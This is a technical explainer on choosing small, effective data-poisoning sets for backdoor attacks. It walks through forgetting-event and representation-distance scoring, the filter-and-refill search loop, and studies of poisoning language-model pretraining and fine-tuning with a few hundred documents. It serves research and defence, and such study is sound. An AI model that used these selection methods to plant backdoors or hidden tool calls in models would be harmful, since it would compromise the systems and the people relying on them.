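# Approximate search for small data-poisoning sets in neural network training

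## Choosing which training samples to corrupt

In a data-poisoning attack, someone corrupts part of the data used to train a machine learning model. The attacker changes only the data, and the damage occurs when the victim trains the model as usual. An attacker who can corrupt only a few samples has to choose which ones. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so researchers have developed approximate searches for small sets that are unusually effective.

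Most of this research concerns backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from corrupted training samples and that appears only when an input contains the trigger, a pattern that the attacker adds. For example, an attacker could target a network that reads handwritten digits by painting a small white square in the corner of some training images and changing their labels to 7. The trained network still reads an ordinary 3 as a 3, because it also learned from thousands of clean examples. But it reads a 3 with the square as a 7, because the square always came with that label in training. The white square is a common example, and *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) uses it to reproduce BadNets, the earliest backdoor attack. *BadNets* (2017) itself used, among other triggers, a yellow square on pictures of traffic signs.

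The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the trained model shows the attacker's target behaviour, here the answer 7. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, and both are easy to achieve on simple image data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a plain logistic regression on handwritten digits with 5% of the data poisoned reached an attack success rate of 98.6%. Its clean accuracy changed by 0.05 percentage points, so a victim who checked only clean accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

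The attacker in the digit example changes labels, so anyone who looks at the data can see a 3 labeled 7. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the square only to genuine 7s, and the labels stay correct. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on text that attaches a particular prompt to some texts of the target class. Keeping the labels correct shrinks the candidate set, meaning all the training samples that the attacker could corrupt. With 50,000 images in ten equal classes, a clean-label attacker can choose from 5,000 images, while an attacker who changes labels can choose from all 50,000. The clean-label attack is also harder because the strokes of a genuine 7 already account for its label, so the network is less likely to learn to rely on the square.

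### What the attacker controls

The threat model, which states what an attacker can do and know, is narrow in this literature: the attacker can alter only data. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in language models, does not let the attacker modify the clean data, the victim's architecture or the training algorithm. *BadNets* assumed a much stronger attacker, who carried out all of the training for a customer and returned a finished network.

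An attacker who only supplies data is also more limited in how much they can corrupt. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder may poison most or all of the training data, whereas a data supplier must avoid alerting the builder. Research on data-only attackers has therefore mostly kept to poisoning ratios of 5% or less. The poisoning ratio is the number of corrupted samples divided by the number of clean ones, though some papers divide by the whole training set. The two definitions give nearly the same value at ratios this low.

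Papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows about the victim, and in what they mean by "white-box". *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the victim's architecture, optimiser and training settings, and can therefore train models under the same conditions. Muhamed and colleagues use the term for access to the victim model's parameters, activations and gradients, which is much more access. In either case, the attacker can privately train a scoring model, or proxy, to test candidate samples. If the proxy differs from the victim's model, a set that worked on the proxy may work less well on the victim.

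### The selection problem

Xia and colleagues turned the choice of samples into an optimisation problem. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $C$ the candidate set with trigger and target label already applied, and $S$ the poison set, the $K$ corrupted samples that finally go into the victim's training data. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker wants

$$\max_{S \subseteq C,\; |S| = K} A(S), \qquad A(S) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{x \in V} \mathbb{1}\left[ f_{\theta(S)}(\tau(x)) = t \right],$$

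where

$$\theta(S) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D \cup S} L\left(f_\theta(x), y\right).$$

The first line is the attack success rate. $V$ is a set of test inputs, $\tau$ adds the trigger, $t$ is the target behaviour, and the bracket counts 1 whenever the model $f$ produces $t$. The second line is the victim's training: the parameters $\theta$ are those that give the smallest total loss $L$ on clean data and poison set together. Xia and colleagues add the condition that clean accuracy must not fall below a floor. (They also write the training loss as two separate averages, one over the clean data and one over the poison set. Taken literally, that would give a handful of poisoned samples as much weight as all the clean data; a victim who shuffles everything together minimises the plain sum above.)

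The problem has two levels because one optimisation sits inside the other. The attacker chooses $S$, but $A(S)$ depends on $S$ only through $\theta(S)$, and finding $\theta(S)$ directly requires training a model. Evaluating each set therefore takes one full training run plus a test.

The choice is also discrete. An image is either in the poison set or out of it, so the attacker cannot improve the set by small steps along a gradient, as training does with the parameters, and has to try different sets instead. Muhamed and colleagues give a small example in which 9 samples can be chosen from 900 candidates in about $10^{21}$ ways, while the practical budget is a few hundred runs. At one second per run, trying every set would take more than 30 trillion years. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, and at a poisoning ratio of 1% the attacker picks 500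 of them, which can be done in about $2 \times 10^{1214}$ ways.

A corrupted sample's contribution is the change in attack success when it joins a particular set, $A(S \cup \{z\}) - A(S)$, and that change can depend on which samples $S$ already contains. For example, a second image almost identical to the first may contribute nothing. If the effects of the samples added up, the attacker could measure each sample once and take the top 500. Because they may not, practical methods give each sample a score, a quickly computed estimate of how much it helps, and rely on that score remaining informative when the other samples in the set change. The most common method, the filter-and-refill loop, repeatedly scores a small pool of corrupted samples, discards the lowest-scoring ones and draws random replacements.

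A poisoned sample's effect depends on the clean data as well as on the other poisoned samples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%. They suggest that in the first training set, either the patch or the shapes of the digits carrying it could explain the label 7, and that the added clean images ruled out the shapes. The poison set was the same in both runs, so an attacker or evaluator who tests a poison set with the wrong clean data can badly misjudge its effect.

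The measured effect of a poisoning set varies between training runs, because each run starts from random numbers and shuffles the data. The minimum in the formula stands for wherever a particular run ends. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models of 1.7 billion parameters from three random seeds at the same poisoning rate. The final attack success rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, where a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the behaviour. With this much variation, one run per set is not enough to tell which of two sets is better unless the gap between them is very wide.

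### Random selection and the smallest sufficient set

Any search has to beat the baseline of corrupting $K$ candidates drawn at random. Xia and colleagues note that almost all earlier attacks chose samples this way, which amounts to assuming that every sample contributes equally. Evaluators usually do the same when they test how vulnerable a model is, although Muhamed and colleagues measured success rates from 3% to 80% when they changed only the choice of set.

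Random selection is a stronger baseline than it looks, because an attacker with spare computing time can draw many random sets, train on each and keep the best. To allow for this, Xia and colleagues ran their own search 3 times and random selection 30 times, for the same total computing time, and compared the best runs. Without measurement noise, the best of 30 random sets would have a 96% chance of being in the top tenth of all sets, but only a 26% chance of being in the top hundredth. A search is therefore worth the extra computation only for finding exceptional sets, which random draws rarely include.

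The formulation above fixes the set size $K$ and maximises the success rate. Often it is more useful to know how few samples are enough to reach a given success rate, say 90%. One can estimate this by running the search at several values of $K$, interpolating linearly between the results, and finding where the line crosses the target. Xia and colleagues did this for selected and random sets, then expressed the size of the selected set as a percentage of the size of the random set.

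The percentage of samples saved by selection depends partly on how steeply success rises with the size of a random set. Suppose random sets reach 90% success with 500 samples and 94% with 750, and a selected set of 500 reaches 92%. By linear interpolation, random sets would need 625 samples to reach 92%, so selection saves 125 of 625, or a fifth. If random sets needed 750 samples to reach 92%, the same selected set would save a third. Near the ceiling, where success rises slowly, a small gain in success or a small measurement error can therefore greatly increase the estimated saving. The result is also only an upper estimate of the smallest sufficient size, since the search may have missed a better set.

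### How small a poison set can be

Attackers want small poisoning sets because they require less access to the training data and leave less for defenders to find. Defenders also need to know how few poisoned samples are enough, because that number determines how thorough their filtering has to be. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and an attacker has planted 1,000, a filter that catches three quarters of them still leaves enough for the attack to succeed.

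Until recently, studies of poisoning in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from web text, expressed the attacker's budget as a percentage, such as 0.1% of the data. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage requires more poisoned documents, which made the attack look harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model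 produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The threshold for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and it barely changed with model size, although the largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Results were similar in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. When Souly and colleagues raised the clean data for an 8-billion-parameter model from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

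The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but further training on clean data slowly weakened a related backdoor. In its own account of the study, Anthropic, which took part, left open whether the pattern would hold for larger models and more complex behaviours.

For at least one harder behaviour, 250 documents are far too few. Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data so that a model, after clean post-training, would run an attacker's command on the user's machine. In their tests, 250 documents produced no success at any model size, and 2,500 produced at most 1.4%, even with 32 attempts allowed per prompt. With 50,000 documents, a model of 1.7 billion parameters reached 20.8%, while a model of 4 billion, trained on two and a half times as much text, reached only 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single seed, and results in this study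 vary too much between seeds for the comparison to be strong evidence of dilution.

Later fine-tuning studies mostly agree that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but they disagree about how many are needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Clarke and colleagues found a case in which the share did matter, and a smaller share unexpectedly worked better. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German after a trigger, and it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples, it answered 72.0% of triggered prompts in German.

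At the smallest poisoning budgets, individual samples start to matter, and a few badly chosen ones can noticeably weaken the attack. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned instruction tuning, compares 10 poisoned examples with 20 (2% of the training set). Doubling the number raised attack success in 7 of 8 configurations, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%.

For web-scale pretraining, the case for careful selection is weaker. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million or so captioned images. Anthropic likewise argues that attackers were limited more by access to data that would end up in a training set than by the exact number of samples they could insert. Still, Souly and colleagues built their documents from random text, and Hu and colleagues drew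 topics and styles at random for theirs. Neither group searched for an especially effective set, so their counts are for random selection, and a well-chosen set might need fewer samples.

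## Filtering and refilling by forgetting events

In 2022, Xia and colleagues published what they believed was the first method for choosing an especially effective poison set. Their Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS), which they applied to image classifiers, introduced the filter-and-refill loop. FUS scores a corrupted sample by how often the network learns and then forgets it during training.

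### Counting forgetting events

The score comes from research on ordinary training. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a forgetting event as a step at which a network misclassifies an example it classified correctly one step earlier. On CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the training images had no forgetting event in any of five training runs. When the researchers deleted the least-forgotten images first, they could remove 30% of the training set and keep about the same test accuracy, whereas random deletion lowered accuracy quickly. They concluded that the examples a network tends to forget mostly determine the boundary between classes.

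Xia and colleagues asked whether the same holds for poisoned samples. Here the "correct" answer is the attacker's target $t$. In an extended version of the work by the same group, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, wrote the count as a sum over epochs, or passes through the training data. In the notation used above, it is

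$$F(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{E-1} \mathbb{1}\left[ f_{\theta_s}(\tau(x)) = t \ \text{ and } \ f_{\theta_{s+1}}(\tau(x)) \neq t \right],$$

where $E$ is the number of epochs and $\theta_s$ are the parameters after epoch $s$. Suppose the target is "airplane" and the sample is a picture of a truck with the trigger added. Over eight epochs the network labels it truck, airplane, truck, airplane, airplane, truck, airplane, airplane. The label changes from airplane to something else twice, so $F = 2$.

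A picture that the network labels "airplane" from the second epoch onwards has a count of 0, and so does one that it never labels "airplane", because there is nothing to forget. Toneva and colleagues ranked examples that the network never learned as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. The formula for poisoned samples has no such rule, so the hardest samples would share the bottom rank with the easiest. These hard samples are probably rare when the trigger is easy to learn.

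Xia and colleagues trained the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 poisoned images and 50,000 clean ones (a poisoning ratio of 0.05). Of the poisoned images, 66.1% had no forgetting events, 17.0% had one and 16.9% had at least two. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on the smaller VGG-13 and found that about 62% had none, averaged over five runs.

These shares are surprisingly high, given that about nine in ten of the poisoned images have the wrong label. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed a fifth of the labels in CIFAR-10, the network forgot every mislabelled image at least once or never learned it. The networks and training schedules differ, but the trigger probably explains the contrast. Nothing in a randomly mislabelled image predicts its label, so the network has to memorise each one separately. Poisoned images all share a pattern that predicts their label, and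 once the network has learned that pattern, it classifies most of them correctly from then on. The samples it keeps forgetting would then be those whose own content competes most strongly with the trigger.

Xia and colleagues tested whether a sample's number of forgetting events tracks its contribution to the attack by removing growing shares of the 2,500 poisoned images, lowest counts first, and remeasuring attack success. Success hardly changed until 40% of the images were gone. It declined between 40% and 60%, even though every image removed up to that point had a count of zero. Beyond 60% it fell rapidly, which the researchers attributed to the loss of images with at least one forgetting event, although their own counts show that these are only removed from about 66% onward. Random removal lowered success from the start. Li and colleagues also removed images with the highest counts first,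 which damaged the attack most.

The decline between 40% and 60% shows that images with a count of zero can still contribute. The first thousand zero-count images removed were redundant while the rest were present, but the next few hundred were not, even though they all had the same score. A sample's contribution depended on how many others were left.

This evidence also concerns large groups of samples, so it supports discarding low scorers in bulk but doesn't show that a sample forgotten six times is worth more than one forgotten three times. On clean data, Toneva and colleagues found that the relationship reversed at the top, where some of the most-forgotten examples seemed to hurt accuracy, possibly because they were outliers or had wrong labels.

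### Why not score every candidate at once

The simplest way to use the count would be to train once on a large pool and keep the $K$ samples with the highest counts. Li and colleagues call this greedy selection and point out that both small and large pools cause problems. An attacker who needs 500 samples and scores 1,000 leaves 49,000 CIFAR-10 candidates unexamined. To examine them all in one run, the attacker would have to add a triggered copy of every training image, which would make half of the training data poisoned.

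Xia and colleagues found that the number of never-forgotten samples rose as the pool grew. In the repeat by Li and colleagues, it rose linearly with the poisoning ratio. The number of samples forgotten more than once stayed about the same. According to the researchers, the trigger is very easy to learn, and with more poisoned samples the network learns it sooner and more firmly, before differences between samples can appear.

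A sample's forgetting count depends on the pool it is trained in, which matters for any search that reuses scores. The same image can score 3 in one pool and 0 in another. If each sample had a fixed tendency to be forgotten, doubling the pool would roughly double the number of samples forgotten more than once. That number stayed flat, so a given sample must on average be forgotten less often in a larger pool.

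A general fall in the counts need not change the order of the samples, but it leaves more of them tied at zero. In the pool of 2,500, 66.1% of the samples had a count of zero, so a rule that discards the lowest half has to choose among samples that the count can't distinguish. In a pool of 500, ties at zero should be less common because repeatedly forgotten samples make up a larger share of the pool.

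### The loop, line by line

FUS keeps the pool at the final size $K$ throughout and reaches more of the candidate set by replacing part of the pool after each round. Its two parameters are the filtration ratio $\alpha$, the fraction of the pool discarded in each round, and the number of rounds $N$. Xia and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ and $N = 10$ by default. For CIFAR-10 with $K = 500$, the printed algorithm runs as follows.

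1. The attacker defines the candidate set, which contains a triggered copy of each of the 50,000 training images, labelled with the target class.
2. The attacker draws 500 candidates at random. These form the first pool.
3. The attacker trains a new network from scratch for 60 epochs on the 50,000 clean images and the pool, and counts the forgetting events of each pool member.
4. The attacker discards the 250 members with the lowest counts.
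5. The attacker draws 250 candidates at random and adds them, which brings the pool back to 500.
6. After ten rounds of steps 3 to 5, the attacker uses the pool as the poison set.

The search takes ten full training runs. It scores 500 samples in the first round and at most 250 new ones in each of the next nine, for a total of at most 2,750 (5.5% of the candidate set). If the relative ranking of samples never changed from one pool to the next, the 250 samples left after the last filtering step would be the best 250 of all those scored.

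The printed algorithm uses only the forgetting counts and never measures attack success, although each round produces a backdoored network that the attacker could test. If the counts were misleading, the loop would keep selecting the wrong samples, and the attacker would find out only when testing the final set.

Because of the order of steps 4 and 5, the loop refills the pool just before returning it, so 250 of the 500 samples in the final poison set come straight from a random draw. The loop has never scored these samples, except for a few that it may have scored and discarded in an earlier round. In general, a fraction $\alpha$ of the returned set is unscored. The longer algorithm that Li and colleagues published a year later also ends with a refill, but they also tried a filtration ratio that shrinks over the rounds, which leaves a smaller share unscored.

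In the first paper, Xia and colleagues describe a single round, $N = 1$, as equivalent to greedily keeping the high-contribution samples. But in the printed pseudocode, a single round keeps the better half of a random pool and fills the other half with new random samples. Either the description is imprecise or the experiments used a program that differed from the pseudocode. The group released its code, but the pseudocode alone doesn't show whether that code also refills after the last round.

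One of the paper's experiments does fit the printed order. It runs the loop with $\alpha = 1.0$, which discards the whole pool in every round. That setting would return an empty set unless the loop refills the pool after the final filtering step. If it does, the published results come from sets in which only half the samples were selected, so they understate how much better high-scoring samples are than random ones.

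### How the filtration ratio and the number of rounds affect the result

The table shows the attack success rates that Xia and colleagues measured for six values of $\alpha$ at poisoning ratios of 1% and 3%. It also shows the composition of the returned set at 1%, derived from the printed algorithm with ten rounds and a pool of 500.

| $\alpha$ | Samples scored over ten rounds (at most) | Scored samples in the returned set | Unscored samples in the returned set | Attack success at 1% | Attack success at 3% |
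|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 950 | 450 | 50 | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| 0.3 | 1,850 | 350 | 150 | 92.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 2,750 | 250 | 250 | 92.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.7 | 3,650 | 150 | 350 | 91.3% | 98.7% |
| 0.9 | 4,550 | 50 | 450 | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 0 | 500 | 87.6% | 96.3% |

Values of 0.3 and 0.5 work best. Xia and colleagues explain that a small $\alpha$ renews the pool too slowly and that a large one prevents the search from converging. The final refill accounts for the second effect, because at $\alpha = 0.9$ the loop scores more samples than at 0.5 but keeps only 50 of them and fills the other 450 places at random. At 1.0 the whole returned set is drawn at random, so the bottom row is in effect a random baseline.

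Even a minority of selected samples seems to help. At $\alpha = 0.7$, only 150 of the 500 samples have passed a filtering step, but success at 1% is still 3.7 points above the bottom row. The paper reports one figure per setting and no spread, so the 0.2-point difference between $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ means little. Li and colleagues compared these two values again on VGG-13 with 15 rounds, and tested each resulting poison set under 16 combinations of network and training settings. Mean success was 92.1% with $\alpha = 0.3$ and 91.6% with $\alpha = 0.5$, compared with 87.1% for random selection.

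They also replaced the forgetting count with the probability that the finished network assigns to the target label. Mean success dropped to 90.9% with $\alpha = 0.3$ and to 89.0% with $\alpha = 0.5$. They attribute the drop to the probability reflecting only the final state of the network, whereas the count draws on the whole course of training. Both scores beat random selection, so the loop does not depend entirely on forgetting events, but it works better with them.

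Xia and colleagues tested the number of rounds by running the loop for up to 20 rounds at a poisoning ratio of 2% and averaging ten runs. Success rose gradually with each round and more slowly after the tenth, so they chose ten. The rise is indirect evidence that scores carry over between pools, because ten rounds of filtering would do no better than one if a score were informative only about the pool in which it was measured.

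The search would be expected to slow down like this even with a perfect score. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ranks that stay stable between rounds, the scored half of the returned set would be the top half of all samples scored after one round, the top third after two and the top eleventh after ten. Another ten rounds would double the total computation but only narrow this to the top twenty-first. The flattening curve therefore does not show that the search had found the best available set.

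### Results when the attacker knows the victim's settings

In their main, white-box experiment, Xia and colleagues compared the best of 3 FUS searches with the best of 30 random sets at each poisoning ratio. A ten-round search takes ten training runs, so the three searches took 30 runs, the same as the random sets, plus three more to test the selected sets.

On CIFAR-10, the best FUS set had a success rate 2 to 5 percentage points higher than the best random set, and FUS needed 25% to 53% fewer poisoned samples to reach the same success rate. On ImageNet-10, which consists of ten categories that the researchers picked at random from the ImageNet collection, the success rate was 4 to 5 points higher, and FUS needed 26% to 32% fewer poisoned samples.

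Comparing best runs puts FUS at a disadvantage, because its best result comes from three tries and the best random result from thirty. If the results of both methods varied equally and followed a normal distribution, the extra tries would give random selection an average advantage of about 1.2 standard deviations. Random sets varied little in these experiments. For four target classes, the best of ten beat the average by only 0.7 to 1.1 points. The advantage was therefore probably less than one point, and the typical gain from FUS was probably somewhat larger than the best-run comparison suggests.

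The best of three runs does not show what result an attacker should expect from a single search, or how often a search ends in a mediocre set. The best result may also partly reflect a lucky training run, so the winning set would probably do slightly worse if someone trained on it again. Separating the quality of a set from luck in training would require retraining several times on each chosen set.

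Li and colleagues partly addressed this in later experiments by reporting averages. On VGG-13, random selection reached mean success rates of 81.9% to 84.0% across the ten CIFAR-10 target classes, while FUS reached 87.5% to 92.2%. The gain for each target was between 4.9 and 8.8 points, and the reported spread within either method was at most 2.1 points. These searches used 15 rounds and a shrinking filtration ratio, so they do not exactly repeat the original experiment, but they make it very unlikely that the advantage came from a few lucky runs.

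### Results when the attacker does not know them

An attacker who supplies data usually does not know how the victim will train. Xia and colleagues therefore tested the selected sets on victims with four architectures, two optimisers, three batch sizes and four learning rates. The selected sets beat random ones by 1 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 to 8 on ImageNet-10. Selection saved 14% to 59% of the samples on CIFAR-10 and 9% to 49% on ImageNet-10.

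The largest saving on CIFAR-10 is higher here than when the attacker knows the victim's settings. But the saving depends on the success curve for random sets, which differs between victims, so a 59% saving against one victim does not necessarily mean a better set than a 53% saving against another. The gain in percentage points is easier to interpret, although it also shrinks when random selection already has a success rate close to 100%.

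In the later paper, Li and colleagues searched with VGG-13 and the optimiser SGD. Across the 16 combinations tested with $\alpha = 0.3$, the gain over random selection was largest, at 8.3 points, when the victim used exactly those settings. The gain averaged 6.4 points over the eight combinations with SGD, which included three other architectures. It averaged 3.6 points over the eight with a different optimiser, Adam, and was only 0.6 points in one of them.

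Adam victims were also more vulnerable to random sets, which left less room for selection to improve on them. This explains only part of the difference, because selection removed about 43% of the remaining failures for the SGD victims and about 33% for the Adam victims. On ImageNet-10, Li and colleagues report two cases in which selected and random sets did about equally well, and both victims used Adam with the higher of its two learning rates. Changing the optimiser therefore appears to weaken the selected set more than changing the architecture does. An evaluator who varies only the architecture could overestimate how well these sets transfer.

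The search also works less well when the attacker has less of the victim's data. In the experiments above, the attacker can train the scoring model on all of the victim's clean images. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker only a quarter of CIFAR-10, mean success over the 16 combinations fell from 92.3% to 89.7%. Random selection achieves 87.1%, so half of the gain disappeared. A quarter of the data still offers 12,500 candidates, and the search scores about 2,600 at most, so the attacker did not run out. They suspect that the smaller data set distorts the scores, which would fit the finding by Clarke and colleagues that clean data can change what a poison set does.

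### What makes the selected samples effective

Xia and colleagues looked at the original classes of the selected images for a simpler explanation of the gain. FUS picks more images from classes that resemble the target. When the target was "truck", for example, the most common original class was "automobile". In later experiments by Li and colleagues, trucks made up 19.6% of the selected images when the target was "automobile", about twice their share of the data set.

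If this mix of classes caused the gain, an attacker could skip the search and draw random images in the same proportions. The researchers tried this for four targets, with ten runs each. Mean success rates were 95.5% to 95.8% for random sets with the same class mix as the FUS sets, and 95.4% to 95.7% for random sets with equal class shares. Li and colleagues repeated the control for all ten targets. Matching the class mix raised or lowered mean success by at most 1.4 points, while FUS raised it by at least 4.9 points. They call the class distribution a symptom and not a cause. The control rules out class proportions as the cause of the gain but does not show which features within a class make an image effective.

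Which samples are most effective depends partly on the trigger. Li and colleagues searched with one trigger image and then attacked with another. Sets selected with one image also worked well with the other triggers, but sets selected with a different image transferred poorly. The researchers conclude that the effect comes from the combination of sample and trigger, and they expect it to carry over best between similar triggers. A defender therefore cannot run the search once and use the result as a list of the most dangerous images in a data set for all triggers.

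The main practical obstacle is that every round needs a full training run to obtain one set of counts. Li and colleagues concede that this makes the search impractical for large or complex models.

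## Scoring after a few epochs, and the claim that order is kept

In *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Wu, Han and colleagues proposed a less computationally demanding score that the attacker can calculate after only six epochs. They kept the filter-and-refill loop and explicitly stated its assumption that samples keep their order when the rest of the pool changes.

### From gradient size to a distance

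The representation distance (RD) score is the distance between the class probabilities that the scoring model gives for a corrupted sample and the answer that the attacker wants. Its derivation starts from how far a sample moves the model's parameters. In the notation used above, one step of training with step size $\eta$ is

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta \sum_{(x,y)} \nabla_\theta L\left(f_{\theta_i}(x), y\right).$$

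Each sample adds its gradient to the sum, and a longer gradient moves the parameters further. Wu and colleagues therefore look for the poison set whose members have the largest total gradient length.

This is the first approximation, because gradient length isn't the same as contribution to attack success. Adding up lengths ignores direction, so two samples that push the parameters in opposite directions count as much as two that push together. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021), whose work on clean data inspired the RD score, proves that leaving one example out of a training step changes how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the missing example's gradient length. A sample with a short gradient therefore has little effect in that step, but one with a long gradient may or may not have a large effect, since long gradients can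 cancel. The theorem justifies discarding samples with very short gradients, but not ranking the rest by gradient length.

The next step is exact. A classifier computes a raw number $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$ and converts the logits into probabilities $p_k$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives the gradient of a poisoned sample as

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = t]\right) \nabla_\theta z_k.$$

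The first factor is the error in the predicted probability of class $k$, where the "correct" class is the target $t$. The second factor has one entry for every parameter in the network, so computing it for each sample is expensive. Wu and colleagues drop it and keep only the length of the vector of errors:

$$\mathrm{RD}(x) = \sqrt{(1 - p_t)^2 + \sum_{k \neq t} p_k^2}.$$

Paul and colleagues, who had used the same formula on clean data, give conditions under which this second approximation works. The logit gradients of different classes must be roughly perpendicular, and they must have similar lengths across classes and examples. If they all have length $c$, the full gradient has length $c \cdot \mathrm{RD}(x)$, so both measures rank the samples in the same order. On clean data, the approximation appeared to become accurate after a few epochs. Wu and colleagues report no such check for poisoned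 samples. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shortcut and describes it as a motivating approximation, not an identity. Lee, Tsai and colleagues also object that RD does not separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the sample's own content, so a model may not learn the trigger well from a high-scoring sample.

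For example, suppose the trigger is added to a picture of a truck and the target is "airplane". If the model gives airplane a probability of 0.1 and truck 0.9, the RD score is 1.27. If it gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.99. The score is 0 when the target has a probability of 1, and 1.41 when another class does.

According to Wu and colleagues, RD orders samples almost as the loss does. The two orders sometimes differ because RD also depends on how the model distributes the remaining probability among the wrong classes. If the model gives airplane and each of the nine other classes a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.95. This is lower than the 0.99 for the picture with an airplane probability of 0.3, although the loss is nearly twice as large (2.30 against 1.20). RD therefore gives higher scores to samples that the model confidently places in one wrong class.

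As a last approximation, the attacker computes RD once per round, from a scoring model trained for six epochs, even though gradients change throughout training.

### Distances instead of counts

A network has to learn a sample before it can forget it, so six epochs allow at most three forgetting events. The count could then take only four values, and many samples in a pool of 50 would tie. Thirty epochs allow up to 15 events, but most samples have few or none. RD is continuous and gives almost every sample a different value.

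Small differences in score may come from the random start of a particular training run, so a finer scale does not by itself make the ranking more reliable. Paul and colleagues measured this effect for gradient length on clean CIFAR-10 images in untrained networks. The ranking from a single random start had a correlation of about 0.75 with the ranking averaged over ten, where 1 would mean the same order. They averaged their scores over ten runs and found this essential for choosing good subsets.

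The loop has no such averaging within a round. A sample that stays in the pool gets a new score every round, which reduces the effect of luck. But a useful sample with one unlucky score leaves the pool and can return only through a random draw.

The two scores also disagree about samples that the network never assigns to the target class. These have a forgetting count of 0, but their RD scores are close to the maximum, so a loop that uses RD keeps them.

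On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, Wu and colleagues allowed 60 scoring epochs for RD (ten rounds of six) and 300 for forgetting counts (ten rounds of 30). They describe RD as needing a few extra epochs, but they trained the victim for 30 epochs, so the search takes as many epochs as two complete training runs. Their figures for forgetting counts are inconsistent, because the caption to the CIFAR-10 results gives 50 epochs per round, which would make 500 in total.

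In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later timed both searches on the same tasks. On CIFAR-10, selection took 354 seconds with RD and 3,542 seconds with forgetting counts. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection with more classes, it took 795 seconds with RD and 18,901 seconds with forgetting counts. RD was at least nine times faster on all three data sets they tried.

### What the order-keeping assumption allows

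Wu and colleagues would ideally pick the set with the highest average RD score. Because a sample's score depends on the rest of its pool, finding that set would require training a scoring model on every possible combination. To avoid this, they rely on the observation that RD scores are "very likely to maintain their order from one combination to another".

Suppose image A scores lower than image B in the first round, and the loop discards A. In the next round, image C joins the pool and scores higher than B. The loop keeps C as if it were better than A, though it has never scored the two together. That ranking is justified only if B would also have scored higher than A in the second pool. If the order of two images can change with the other images in the pool, A might have scored higher than C there, and the attacker would have to try that combination to find out. Assuming that the order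 is kept lets the search compare new images only with survivors and skip combinations that include discarded ones.

Wu and colleagues do not measure how well the order holds. Their main text reports neither the correlation between the same samples' ranks in different pools nor how often two samples swap places. A direct test would put a fixed group of samples into many random pools and compare their order across pools. The paper provides only indirect evidence, the attack success of the final sets.

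They varied the number of rounds between 3 and 13 and found that attack success was generally lower and less consistent with few rounds. As with forgetting counts, this suggests that scores carry over to some extent between pools. However, the search examines so few samples that even a rough order could produce this result. With a pool of 50, ten rounds and 30% of the pool replaced each time, the loop scores at most 185 samples, about 0.4% of the candidates. If the order held perfectly, the 35 samples left after the last filtering step would be the best 35 of those 185, roughly the top fifth. Many samples could change rank between pools and most of the 35 would still be better than average.

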